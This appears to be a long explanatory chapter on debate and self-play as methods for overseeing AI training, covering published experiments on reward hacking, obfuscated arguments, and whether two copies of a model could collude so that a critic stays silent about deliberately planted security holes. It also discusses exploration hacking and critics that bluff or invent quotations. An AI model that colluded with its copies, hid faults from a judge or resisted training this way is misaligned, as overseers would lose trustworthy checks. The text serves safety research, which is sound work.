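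Scoring the disagreement between the reward model and the policy takes little expert time, but using these scores to choose cases for review misses faults on which the two models agree. Over-optimisation makes this worse, because training makes the policy more likely to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including outputs it scores highly by mistake. A company using this method should therefore compare the reward model with a copy of the policy saved before training, and have experts review some cases where the two agree.

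## Training a model in a game against itself

Adding reviewers doesn't help when they all lack the same fact. Suppose a code change relies on a library function that works differently in the company's version than in the documented one. Ten experts who trust the documentation will all approve the change. If the opponent points out the difference, the experts can check it in a minute.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain how an opponent could help in training. One model writes the code change, and a second model, the critic, earns reward by convincing a judge that the change is faulty. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic disputes one step, a call to the library, and the first model cites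 the documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version. A person can then settle the argument by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

CriticGPT learned from people who already knew where the planted bugs were. In a game, the critic earns reward by winning arguments about the policy's current outputs, so nobody has to find the faults beforehand.

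### A short debate with payoffs

In the simplest such game, a solver submits a code change, a critic attacks it, and a judge approves or rejects it. If the judge approves with probability r, the solver's average reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r. This is a *constant-sum game*, because the two rewards always add up to 1. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward doesn't change which choices are best, and it makes this a *zero-sum game*, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

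The table gives invented values of r for two kinds of work and two kinds of attack.

| Solver's work | No critic | Critic names a specific fault | Critic makes a sweeping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Faulty but polished | 90% | 20% | 60% |

Without a critic, training favours faulty work, because the judge approves it slightly more often. With a critic, sound work gets a higher reward under either attack. The critic's best reply to sound work is the sweeping attack, which lowers approval to 70%. Sound work and the sweeping attack therefore form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The solver does sound work in this equilibrium even though the critic behaves badly.

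A slightly worse judge can change the outcome. Suppose the judge approves faulty work 75% of the time after a sweeping attack, instead of 60%. The solver gains by switching to faulty work, and the critic responds by naming specific faults. The solver then returns to sound work, and the critic goes back to sweeping attacks. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the solver submits faulty work about 15% of the time (2 in 13).

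In *self-play*, one model takes both sides, with different instructions for each role, and is trained on the results of both. Its opponent therefore improves as it does. DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way. But the rules of Go always determine the winner correctly, while a judge of code or legal advice can be wrong.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by self-play in a debate with these rules:

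1. Two debaters see the same question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
4. The game is zero-sum, and each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

After training, the system only needs to give the opening answer, because the debate exists to produce the reward.

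In their example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska, and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge reads only this exchange, not a full list of arguments for and against each place. If both debaters play well, each makes its strongest reply, so the single line of argument the judge reads is evidence about all the lines nobody explored.

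The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test in each setting. If it holds, they hope both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium.

They also prove how much a debate could achieve in principle. Replace the human judge with a fast program H that outputs 1 to accept a claim about question q. On its own, the program can answer only questions that are easy to compute. If a debater may supply one piece of evidence x, H can also settle questions where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. With an opponent's reply y, the first debater can win if

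there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, the debate can settle every problem in the class *PSPACE*, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

A weak judge can settle a dispute over a large calculation, such as a count of prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims to know how many primes there are among the first 1,048,576 (2²⁰) whole numbers. The debater must also state how many are in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and the opponent picks that half. The first debater then splits that half and gives two new counts. After 20 rounds, the dispute concerds a single number,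 and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one primality test instead of about a million tests.

The opponent can pick the wrong half every time only if it knows the right counts. The theorem assumes such *optimal play* by debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and list several ways real debates could fall short. People may believe what they want to hear. Training may also go in circles, as in the modified payoff example, where both debaters become honest, they forget how to expose lies, and one starts lying again.

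The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used handwritten digits. Two players saw an image and argued for different digits, one of them correct. They took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier, which acted as the judge. With six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the players, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. The players chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the experiment tested near-optimal play but not whether training would produce it.

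### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. The solver writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The critic points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater beats an opponent with unlimited computing power while using little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

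The method also covers questions people disagree on. In one example, the solver reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes a study as clearly flawed and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree. If the critic disputes this, raters judge that study, and the solver wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

A fixed number of judgments can still be very large. In the version for uncertain judgments, the number depends on K, which measures how strongly small changes in the judgments can affect the conclusion. The protocol uses 192d² ln 100 samples of human judgment for a disputed step, with d = 150K rounded up. For K = 1, this is about 20 million. The proof isn't optimized to keep this number small, so a practical version might need far fewer, but a company can't use the theorem to set a review budget.

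Writing out the whole argument is also demanding. For a code change, the solver would have to document why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument made of steps a person can check may be far too long for an AI to write out, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to break the problem into parts and explore only some of them, as in the prime-counting example.

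### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

Breaking a problem into parts lets a dishonest solver hide an error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report finding this problem in debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

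For example, a quick test shows that a large product of two primes isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest solver can still claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and say that each range contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but can only guess which one if factoring the number is too hard for both debaters.

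If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a random check of one step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. The judge can't side with a critic just for insisting there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search for faults, or robust enough to remain sound despite a few.

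The 2025 protocol that introduced the code example addresses this by changing the critic's job. The solver, called the *prover*, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic, called the *estimator*, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, stating whether it is too high or too low. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error and on getting the direction right. The debate continues with the claim whose probability was disputed, and in the last round human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

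Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides a fault the same way in the next round, the error falls to about 1 point. The prover therefore gets very little reward, and the estimator never has to find the fault.

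Honest provers pay for this protection, because the estimator can also give low probabilities to the steps of a correct argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest prover wins only if its argument is *stable*. Let ε be the largest probability that any one of the smaller answers is wrong. The argument is stable with constant ρ if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

If two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with 100 steps has ρ = 100 if every step has to be right. For code, a stable argument might consist of many overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test.

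If the prover can answer its own smaller claims and its arguments are stable, the prover gives the right answer on almost all questions at equilibrium. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. However, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, which ordinary training noise could easily hide. The bound on the estimator's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per level. For ten claims, this factor is about a billion.

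Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models in a prover-estimator game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but report that the game still gave the models the wrong incentives. Other researchers are looking for methods that need no opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops proofs in which a single AI convinces a judge, even when the computation depends on outside judgments.

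### Google DeepMind's training experiment

Early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, on reading questions where the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. But a company that trains a policy mainly wants the policy's own answers to improve. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe testing at Google DeepMind whether debate training achieves this. *RLAIF* is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the verdicts. *Reward hacking* is their term for a policy exploiting the judge's mistakes.

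The policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, had to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers kept unchanged. They knew the answer to each problem, but in the debate runs they used it only to measure results. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

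The same policy wrote a solution as the solver and an objection of limited length as the critic. It could reason privately before answering in either role. The judge read the problem, the solution and the objection, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − r. For example, if six votes favoured the solver, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. About half of the training data came from each role.

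| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. That improvement is only 2 percentage points, and the researchers care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak. This stability matters because a company without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

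The researchers also measured the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 if all the judge's verdicts are right and 0 if they are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct, and the judge approves 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.61. If the policy learns to write wrong solutions that the judge also approves 90% of the time, the coefficient falls to 0. In the experiment, it fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

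The researchers did only three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and one with true answers. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep training stable. Slower learning may explain some of the delay before the judge's verdicts got worse, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

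The solutions are further evidence that the critic changed what the policy learned. Without a critic, the policy began to insert comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

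The win rate is a poor measure of progress in self-play because it can stay level while both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues therefore had solvers play against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. They saw no clear sign of the circular training that Irving and colleagues had feared.

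### A critic that overpowers the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. The solver has nothing to learn from if nearly every solution loses.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this. The limits also restrict honest criticism, because 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error. This would be a serious drawback for code, where showing that a security hole is real can require a long chain of steps.

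Even with the limits, the critic found some real gaps but also quibbled over wording and wrote in bold and capital letters. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, because its reward came only from rejections. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept a dishonest critic because the company keeps only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. They worry that tricks aimed at the judge may replace useful objections.

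The critic may be worse at persuading the judge than at identifying correct solutions. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for classifying fixed solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

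### A weaker judge and misleading instructions

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. When this judge worked alone, the policy quickly learned to exploit it. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic. The reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so extra rounds seem most useful when the judge can't work out the answer itself.

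The arguments did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's replies used capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with these replies than without them.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training brought its peak accuracy close to that of a normally instructed solver, with or without a critic. The critic again helped keep the judge's verdicts reliable. When the solver and critic were both told to mislead the weakened judge, the solver's peak accuracy was still roughly the same as usual, but the judge's verdicts were worse.

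These instructions are a mild test, as the researchers acknowledge, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn reward than following them. A policy that had learned during training to cooperate with its copy in the other role would be much harder to correct.

Two other remedies did worse than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one made the policy exploit the judge faster, and dividing solutions into short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a steeper fall. Training on only a fifth of the problems also sped up the exploitation. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, weak verdicts on a few tasks could teach a policy habits that spread to many other tasks.

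Mathematics may also make the method look better than it would in other fields, because each problem has a definite answer, which limits how far a persuasive argument can mislead the judge. But mathematics makes the judge's job harder too, because the verdict depends only on the final answer. A judge who spots a flaw in the reasoning may still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer is right, whereas an expert who finds a security hole in a code change can reject it immediately.

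### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics without training any models. A stronger model solved 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own answer without an opponent. The researchers scored the judge with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

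They also measured how often the judge checked the solution for itself before reaching a correct verdict, which appears in the last two columns.

| Solver and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
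| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less itself once it had a critic's opinion to summarise. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

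Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairs, it approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while its rate of wrongly rejecting correct solutions barely changed. On code, adding a second model that argued for its own solution still did less well than debate. This supports giving the model an opponent rather than adding more models that each argue for their own solution.

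Five pairs are too few to establish why debate helped in some cases. The paper reports that the judge's general ability did not predict whether debate helped. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and reports that debate helps when the judge is above a certain ability level. Whichever finding holds, a company can test its own judge and critic on outputs with known faults before it trains on their verdicts.

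Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds after the critic's first statement made no measurable difference. Their critics were untrained and free to agree with the solver. Kenton and colleagues found that replies helped a weak judge, but their critics had learned to win by bluffing, so the solvers had more false objections to answer.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 training experiment that also used mathematics problems and a weaker judge. There, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the policy, which led the other researchers to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The two results may be more similar than they seem, since DeepMind's critic also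 overpowered its judge until its researchers added the word limit.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse because training compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the judge approves 80% of sound solutions and 50% of faulty ones, and these rates fall to 35% and 5% after the critic learns harsher attacks. Sound work still earns 0.30 more reward on average than faulty work, so training favours it as strongly as before. But the judge now rejects 65% of sound work, so the company couldn't use its verdicts to decide which code changes to release.

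It is also unclear whether the critic needs training at all. In Kenton and colleagues' early experiments, a critic left untrained throughout did no better than the judge alone. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result with a less expensive substitute for training. The group generated 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, logic and proof questions and 50 criticisms of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each player chose its most successful outputs.

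Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on some tasks, and adding a critic reduced or removed this loss. Choosing the most effective criticisms brought no significant further gain, but Arcadia Alignment cautions that its samples were too small to detect a modest one. Its method treats each question separately, so it can't show whether a solver would eventually learn a trick that works against the same critic on every question. That possibility may be the main reason to keep updating the critic in long training runs.

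None of these experiments used human experts as judges. Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model on human judgments of debates. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results while a model judges individual outputs. Those audits should include solutions that the judge approved after the critic found no fault. Experts should have enough time to examine the work itself, because if they read only the debate, they depend on the critic to raise the right objection.

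## Whether a model can rig a game against itself

In self-play, the critic earns reward by exposing the solver's faults, but both are copies of one model. Suppose that model has an aim of its own, such as getting a certain kind of security hole into the company's code. The critic could say nothing about the hole and let the solver win. The argument that a model can always rig its own training in this way has four premises:

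1. One model plays both sides.
2. The model cares about something other than winning in its current role.
3. Its copies can coordinate without exchanging a message.
4. Nothing outside the game checks the moves.

If all four are true, the model controls what the result of the game shows. The argument also assumes that playing the game doesn't change the model. But training is meant to change the model, so the dispute is largely about whether an agreement between the copies would survive training.

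### A person playing chess alone

Someone who plays both sides of a chess game and wants White to win can choose poor moves for Black. White's victory is then no evidence of which side had the better opening. All four premises hold in this case.

A good chess player who watched the game would notice Black's blunders, so the trick works only when no such observer is present. The published training experiments do have an observer of this kind. DeepMind's judge was a separate model, so the players couldn't declare a winner themselves. But the judge saw only the solution and the objection, so a critic could keep quiet about a fact the judge needed. The judge might also collude with the system in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate, lists this as a possible failure.

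The preference for White has to come from something other than the reward. The two rewards in DeepMind's game always added up to 1, so a model that tried to maximise its total reward across both roles would have no reason to prefer one result to another.

The chess player also doesn't change between games. Suppose instead that every win for Black strengthened the habits that produced it, whatever the player wanted. The player could then keep making Black lose only if Black almost never won by accident.

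### Coordinating without a message

Two copies of a model can coordinate to some extent without seeing each other's private reasoning, because they have the same weights. If the solver concludes that a hidden fault would serve an aim they share, a critic with the same information will probably conclude the same. But the two have different instructions and read different text, so they won't always agree.

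In the simplest pact, the critic never objects. This takes no skill, but the company would soon notice a critic that approves everything. In a less visible pact, the critic would let through one kind of security hole and report all other faults, so it would have to recognise the holes the solver put there on purpose.

Suppose the solver hides such a hole in 100 code changes, and the critic recognises 90 of them as deliberate. It reports the other ten as ordinary faults and is rewarded for it. Each failure to coordinate therefore becomes a training example of the behaviour the pact forbids, so the copies have to coordinate almost perfectly to keep the pact going.

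### What happens when the critic breaks the pact

The main reply to the rigging argument is that developers reward each role separately. In the earlier payoff example, the judge approved faulty but polished work 90% of the time without a critic and 20% of the time when a critic named a specific fault. A silent critic therefore earns 0.1 on average, and one that reports the fault earns 0.8.

Suppose the model writes eight criticisms of the same faulty change, and only one reports the fault. The average reward is (7 × 0.1 + 0.8) / 8, or about 0.19. The criticism that reports the fault has an advantage of about +0.61, and each of the others has about −0.09. Reporting gets a higher reward than silence, so the pact is not a Nash equilibrium, and training makes reporting more likely whatever reason the model had for staying silent.

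DeepMind's results fit this reply, since the reward overrode the instruction to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues report a similar change in the critics they told to mislead the judge. Early in training, these critics often missed obvious errors or conceded that faulty mathematics was right, as colluding critics would. Later, they invented errors and bluffed. This is weaker evidence, because by then the solver was mostly right and the critics had been told to attack correct solutions.

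### When training never sees a betrayal

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes produces it. If the critic breaks the pact with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it never does so in n attempts is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to a training run with 10,000 chances to report a fault. The last column uses the rule of three.

| Chance of betrayal, q | Expected betrayals | Chance of none | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one |
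|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

If q is 1 in 1,000, a betrayal will almost certainly occur during the run, and training can reinforce it, but at 1 in 1,000,000 there will probably be none. Even if one does occur, it may not be enough to break the pact. If the resulting update doubles q from 1 in 1,000,000 to 2 in 1,000,000, the next 10,000 attempts will still probably contain no betrayals.

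So the reply works against a model that usually keeps the pact, but may fail against one that does so almost without exception. A language model chooses its words partly at random and meets each kind of fault in many forms, so it would have to be remarkably consistent to reach an error rate of one in a million. The Atari policy's probabilities for forbidden moves in Pong fell even lower but later rose, which suggests that continued training could disturb a pact too.

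*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models specially trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning. It also found that current frontier models can reason about resisting but have little tendency to do it.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this kind of holding back as the main threat to reaching the right equilibrium, though it calls that judgment mostly a hunch. It proposes an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model has already tried the strategies that would earn it more reward. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, which the sketch calls a major gap. A reward curve that has levelled off is not enough, because it would also level off if both players had settled into colluding.

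### Starting before the model is inclined to collude

In a DeepMind blog post, Kenton and colleagues accept that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training with models that are not yet inclined to collude, and training them in a way that "locally precludes collusion".

"Locally" refers to small changes in behaviour. If the critic now reports 80% of the faults it notices and starts to report slightly fewer, its reward falls and training pushes the rate back up. It therefore keeps reporting faults, and q never gets close to zero. To collude, both copies would have to change their behaviour together in one large step, but reinforcement learning usually changes a model in small steps.

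The company therefore has to show that the model doesn't collude at the start, but it doesn't have to prove that debate would reform a model that does. This may be difficult because the model has usually had a lot of other training by then, some of which may have rewarded deception. DeepMind's researchers think a company that also wants to use debate as a safeguard after release should first train the models for debate and then run full debates on some of the models' work.

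### Losing without meaning to

A critic can also fail to oppose the solver without planning to. The shared blind spots described earlier are one cause, since a critic can't report a fault that neither copy recognises. Another is that training for one role can change how the model behaves in the other.

In Self-RedTeam, for example, one model plays both an attacker that writes prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and a defender that responds to them (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*). A separate classifier decides whether each prompt and answer is harmful. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or wrongly refuses a harmless request.

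In one of eight trained versions, the attacker refused to write attacks in fewer than 10% of cases. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the two roles share weights, so training the defender to refuse may also have taught the attacker to refuse. This is a simpler explanation than the attacker losing on purpose, which would look similar from the outside. They regard the refusals as a useful safety feature because they make the model harder to misuse, but the refusals also give the defender less practice.

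The right remedy depends on why the critic is silent. If training has made it too cautious, using a critic with separate weights may be enough. If it can't recognise the fault, the company needs a critic with different knowledge. If it recognises the fault and deliberately hides it, a second critic could do the same unless it also has different aims.

Counting missed faults can't distinguish between these causes. The company could also ask the critic whether a particular line is safe. A correct answer would show that the critic can recognise the fault, but not whether it had hidden the fault earlier or just failed to look at that line.

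### An equilibrium in which the defender always refuses

Liu and colleagues prove that if their game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt with a response that the reward model scores as safe. The proof assumes that the defender can always refuse and that a refusal earns zero reward. If a response earned less than zero, the defender could do better by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

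*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that this guarantee also covers a useless defender. In its version of the game, a harmful answer earns −1, a refusal earns 0, and a safe answer earns 0 or more. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts to which no answer can earn more than 0, and the defender refuses everything. The defender can't raise its reward by answering, and the attacker can't lower it by changing the prompts, so this is an equilibrium.

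A defender that refuses harmful requests and answers all others well can also be in equilibrium with such an attacker. Both defenders earn 0, so we can't tell the useful defender from the useless one by the game's result, even though neither player has tried to rig anything.

The game that Liu and colleagues actually trained on is less vulnerable to this. It penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests, half of the starting prompts are harmless, and the attacker gets extra reward for keeping harmless prompts harmless. Suppose each part of the defender's reward is worth 1 point. A defender that always refuses gets 2 points on a harmful prompt and 0 on a harmless one, or 1 on average. A defender that refuses only harmful prompts gets 2 on both, so always refusing is no longer the best reply.

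The problem shrank but remained. On harmless prompts that looked suspicious, the starting model complied 99% of the time, the main trained version 81%, and a version trained without private reasoning only 47%. But the main version gave harmful answers to 24% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 43% for a similar model trained on fixed prompts.

Code review could have the same problem. If a solver gets as much reward for declining a difficult task as for its best attempt, it may learn to decline all difficult tasks. Every change it submits would then pass the critic's review, but the company would get little useful code.

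### Do shared weights weaken the opponent?

La Malfa and colleagues also argue that sharing weights makes the attacker and the defender pull the model in opposite directions, which weakens both. They describe the training update as the sum of the gradients of the defender's expected reward, J_D, and the attacker's, J_A. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest.

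As written, this can't be right. The game is zero-sum, so J_A = −J_D. With a single set of weights, the full gradients are opposites and add up to zero, so the model would learn nothing. They cancel because the full gradient of J_D includes two ways to raise the defender's reward. One is to write better responses, and the other is to write easier attacks, which is how the solitary chess player helps White.

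The formula that La Malfa and colleagues go on to use leaves out this second route, because it credits each role only for the text it wrote. Let g_D be the direction that improves the defender's responses and g_A the direction that improves the attacks. Then

∇J_D = g_D − g_A and ∇J_A = g_A − g_D,

which cancel, whereas role-by-role credit gives the update g_D + g_A. Self-RedTeam does assign credit in this way, so the argument can still apply to it, but only with this extra assumption.

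With role-by-role credit, a small step of size η improves the attacks, measured against an unchanged defender, by about

η(|g_A|² + g_A · g_D).

A training step on shared weights improves the defence, measured against unchanged attacks, by about η(|g_D|² + g_A · g_D). With separate weights, the g_A · g_D term disappears from the improvements in both attack and defence.

Sharing weights can weaken the opponent, but it doesn't have to. Suppose |g_A|² is 4 and |g_D|² is 9. If the shared term is −3, the attacks improve by 1 unit instead of 4, and the defence by 6 instead of 9. This is the interference that La Malfa and colleagues describe. If the shared term is +3, the gains are 7 and 12, so sharing weights helps both players. That could happen if the same knowledge of harmful requests is useful in both roles.

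La Malfa and colleagues also point out that whenever the defender resists an attack, the update makes that attack less likely. They see this as the model learning to avoid prompts it already handles well. But an attacker with its own weights would also drop attacks that fail, so this effect isn't specific to sharing weights.

### The test with separate adapters

La Malfa and colleagues separated the players by freezing a base model and training an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, for each of the two roles. They compared this with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, using seven measures of how well the defender handled harmful requests.

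| Parameters | Separate adapters better | Tied | Shared weights better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 billion | 2 | 0 | 5 |

The adapters did better than shared weights on every measure with the smallest model but worse on most measures with the largest. This suggests that sharing weights does not always ruin the contest.

The results for attackers favour separation more clearly. Against the original 3-billion-parameter model, attackers with their own adapter succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 18% for shared-weight attackers. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 24% and 9%. Each figure comes from 100 requests, and another language model judged success.

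The two methods differ in more than whether the players share weights. Self-RedTeam updated all of the model's weights, while the new method trained only the adapters, which added about 1% to 3% more parameters. Updating all the weights may have damaged the smallest model. Its average score on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5% to 67.1%, but fell only to 73.8% with adapters. The shared-weight attacker at this size also often failed to write a complete prompt, possibly because the model had lost general ability and not because its roles conflicted.

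The main comparison also uses the strongest of several adapter versions for the two smaller models. One of the 7-billion-parameter versions collapsed during training. A cleaner test would compare two adapters with one shared adapter and keep everything else the same.

### Separate weights and other ways of scoring

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGame, a method that makes more changes. The attacker and defender have separate weights, and the game is no longer zero-sum. The full method also has a judge compare two outputs instead of scoring each one, trains on the judge's preferences, and generates training examples with a running average of recent model versions.

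The table gives the share of difficult harmful requests that drew a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B on two standard tests.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| AdvGame with individual scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The third row is the closest comparison with Self-RedTeam. It has separate weights, new rewards and a different judge, but still scores outputs individually. Its improvement over Self-RedTeam was only about a sixth of the full method's on HarmBench and a little over half on WildJailbreak. Much of the benefit therefore came from changes other than separating the players. Because the third row also changes the rewards and the judge, we can't tell from it what separate weights achieve alone.

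Paulus and colleagues changed the rewards because an attacker in a zero-sum game can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which neither refuses properly nor helps. Such a win exposes no useful weakness. In AdvGame, the attacker earns reward when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The players are still rewarded for opposite verdicts, but neither gains from gibberish.

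Giving up zero-sum rewards can also give the players a reason to collude. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the example of a debate that rewards both players when both answers seem good. Each then does better by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. A company that changes the rewards should therefore check what the players can gain together. A shared interest in writing readable text is harmless, but a shared reward whenever a code change is merged would give the critic a reason to approve bad changes.

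### What pricing algorithms learned

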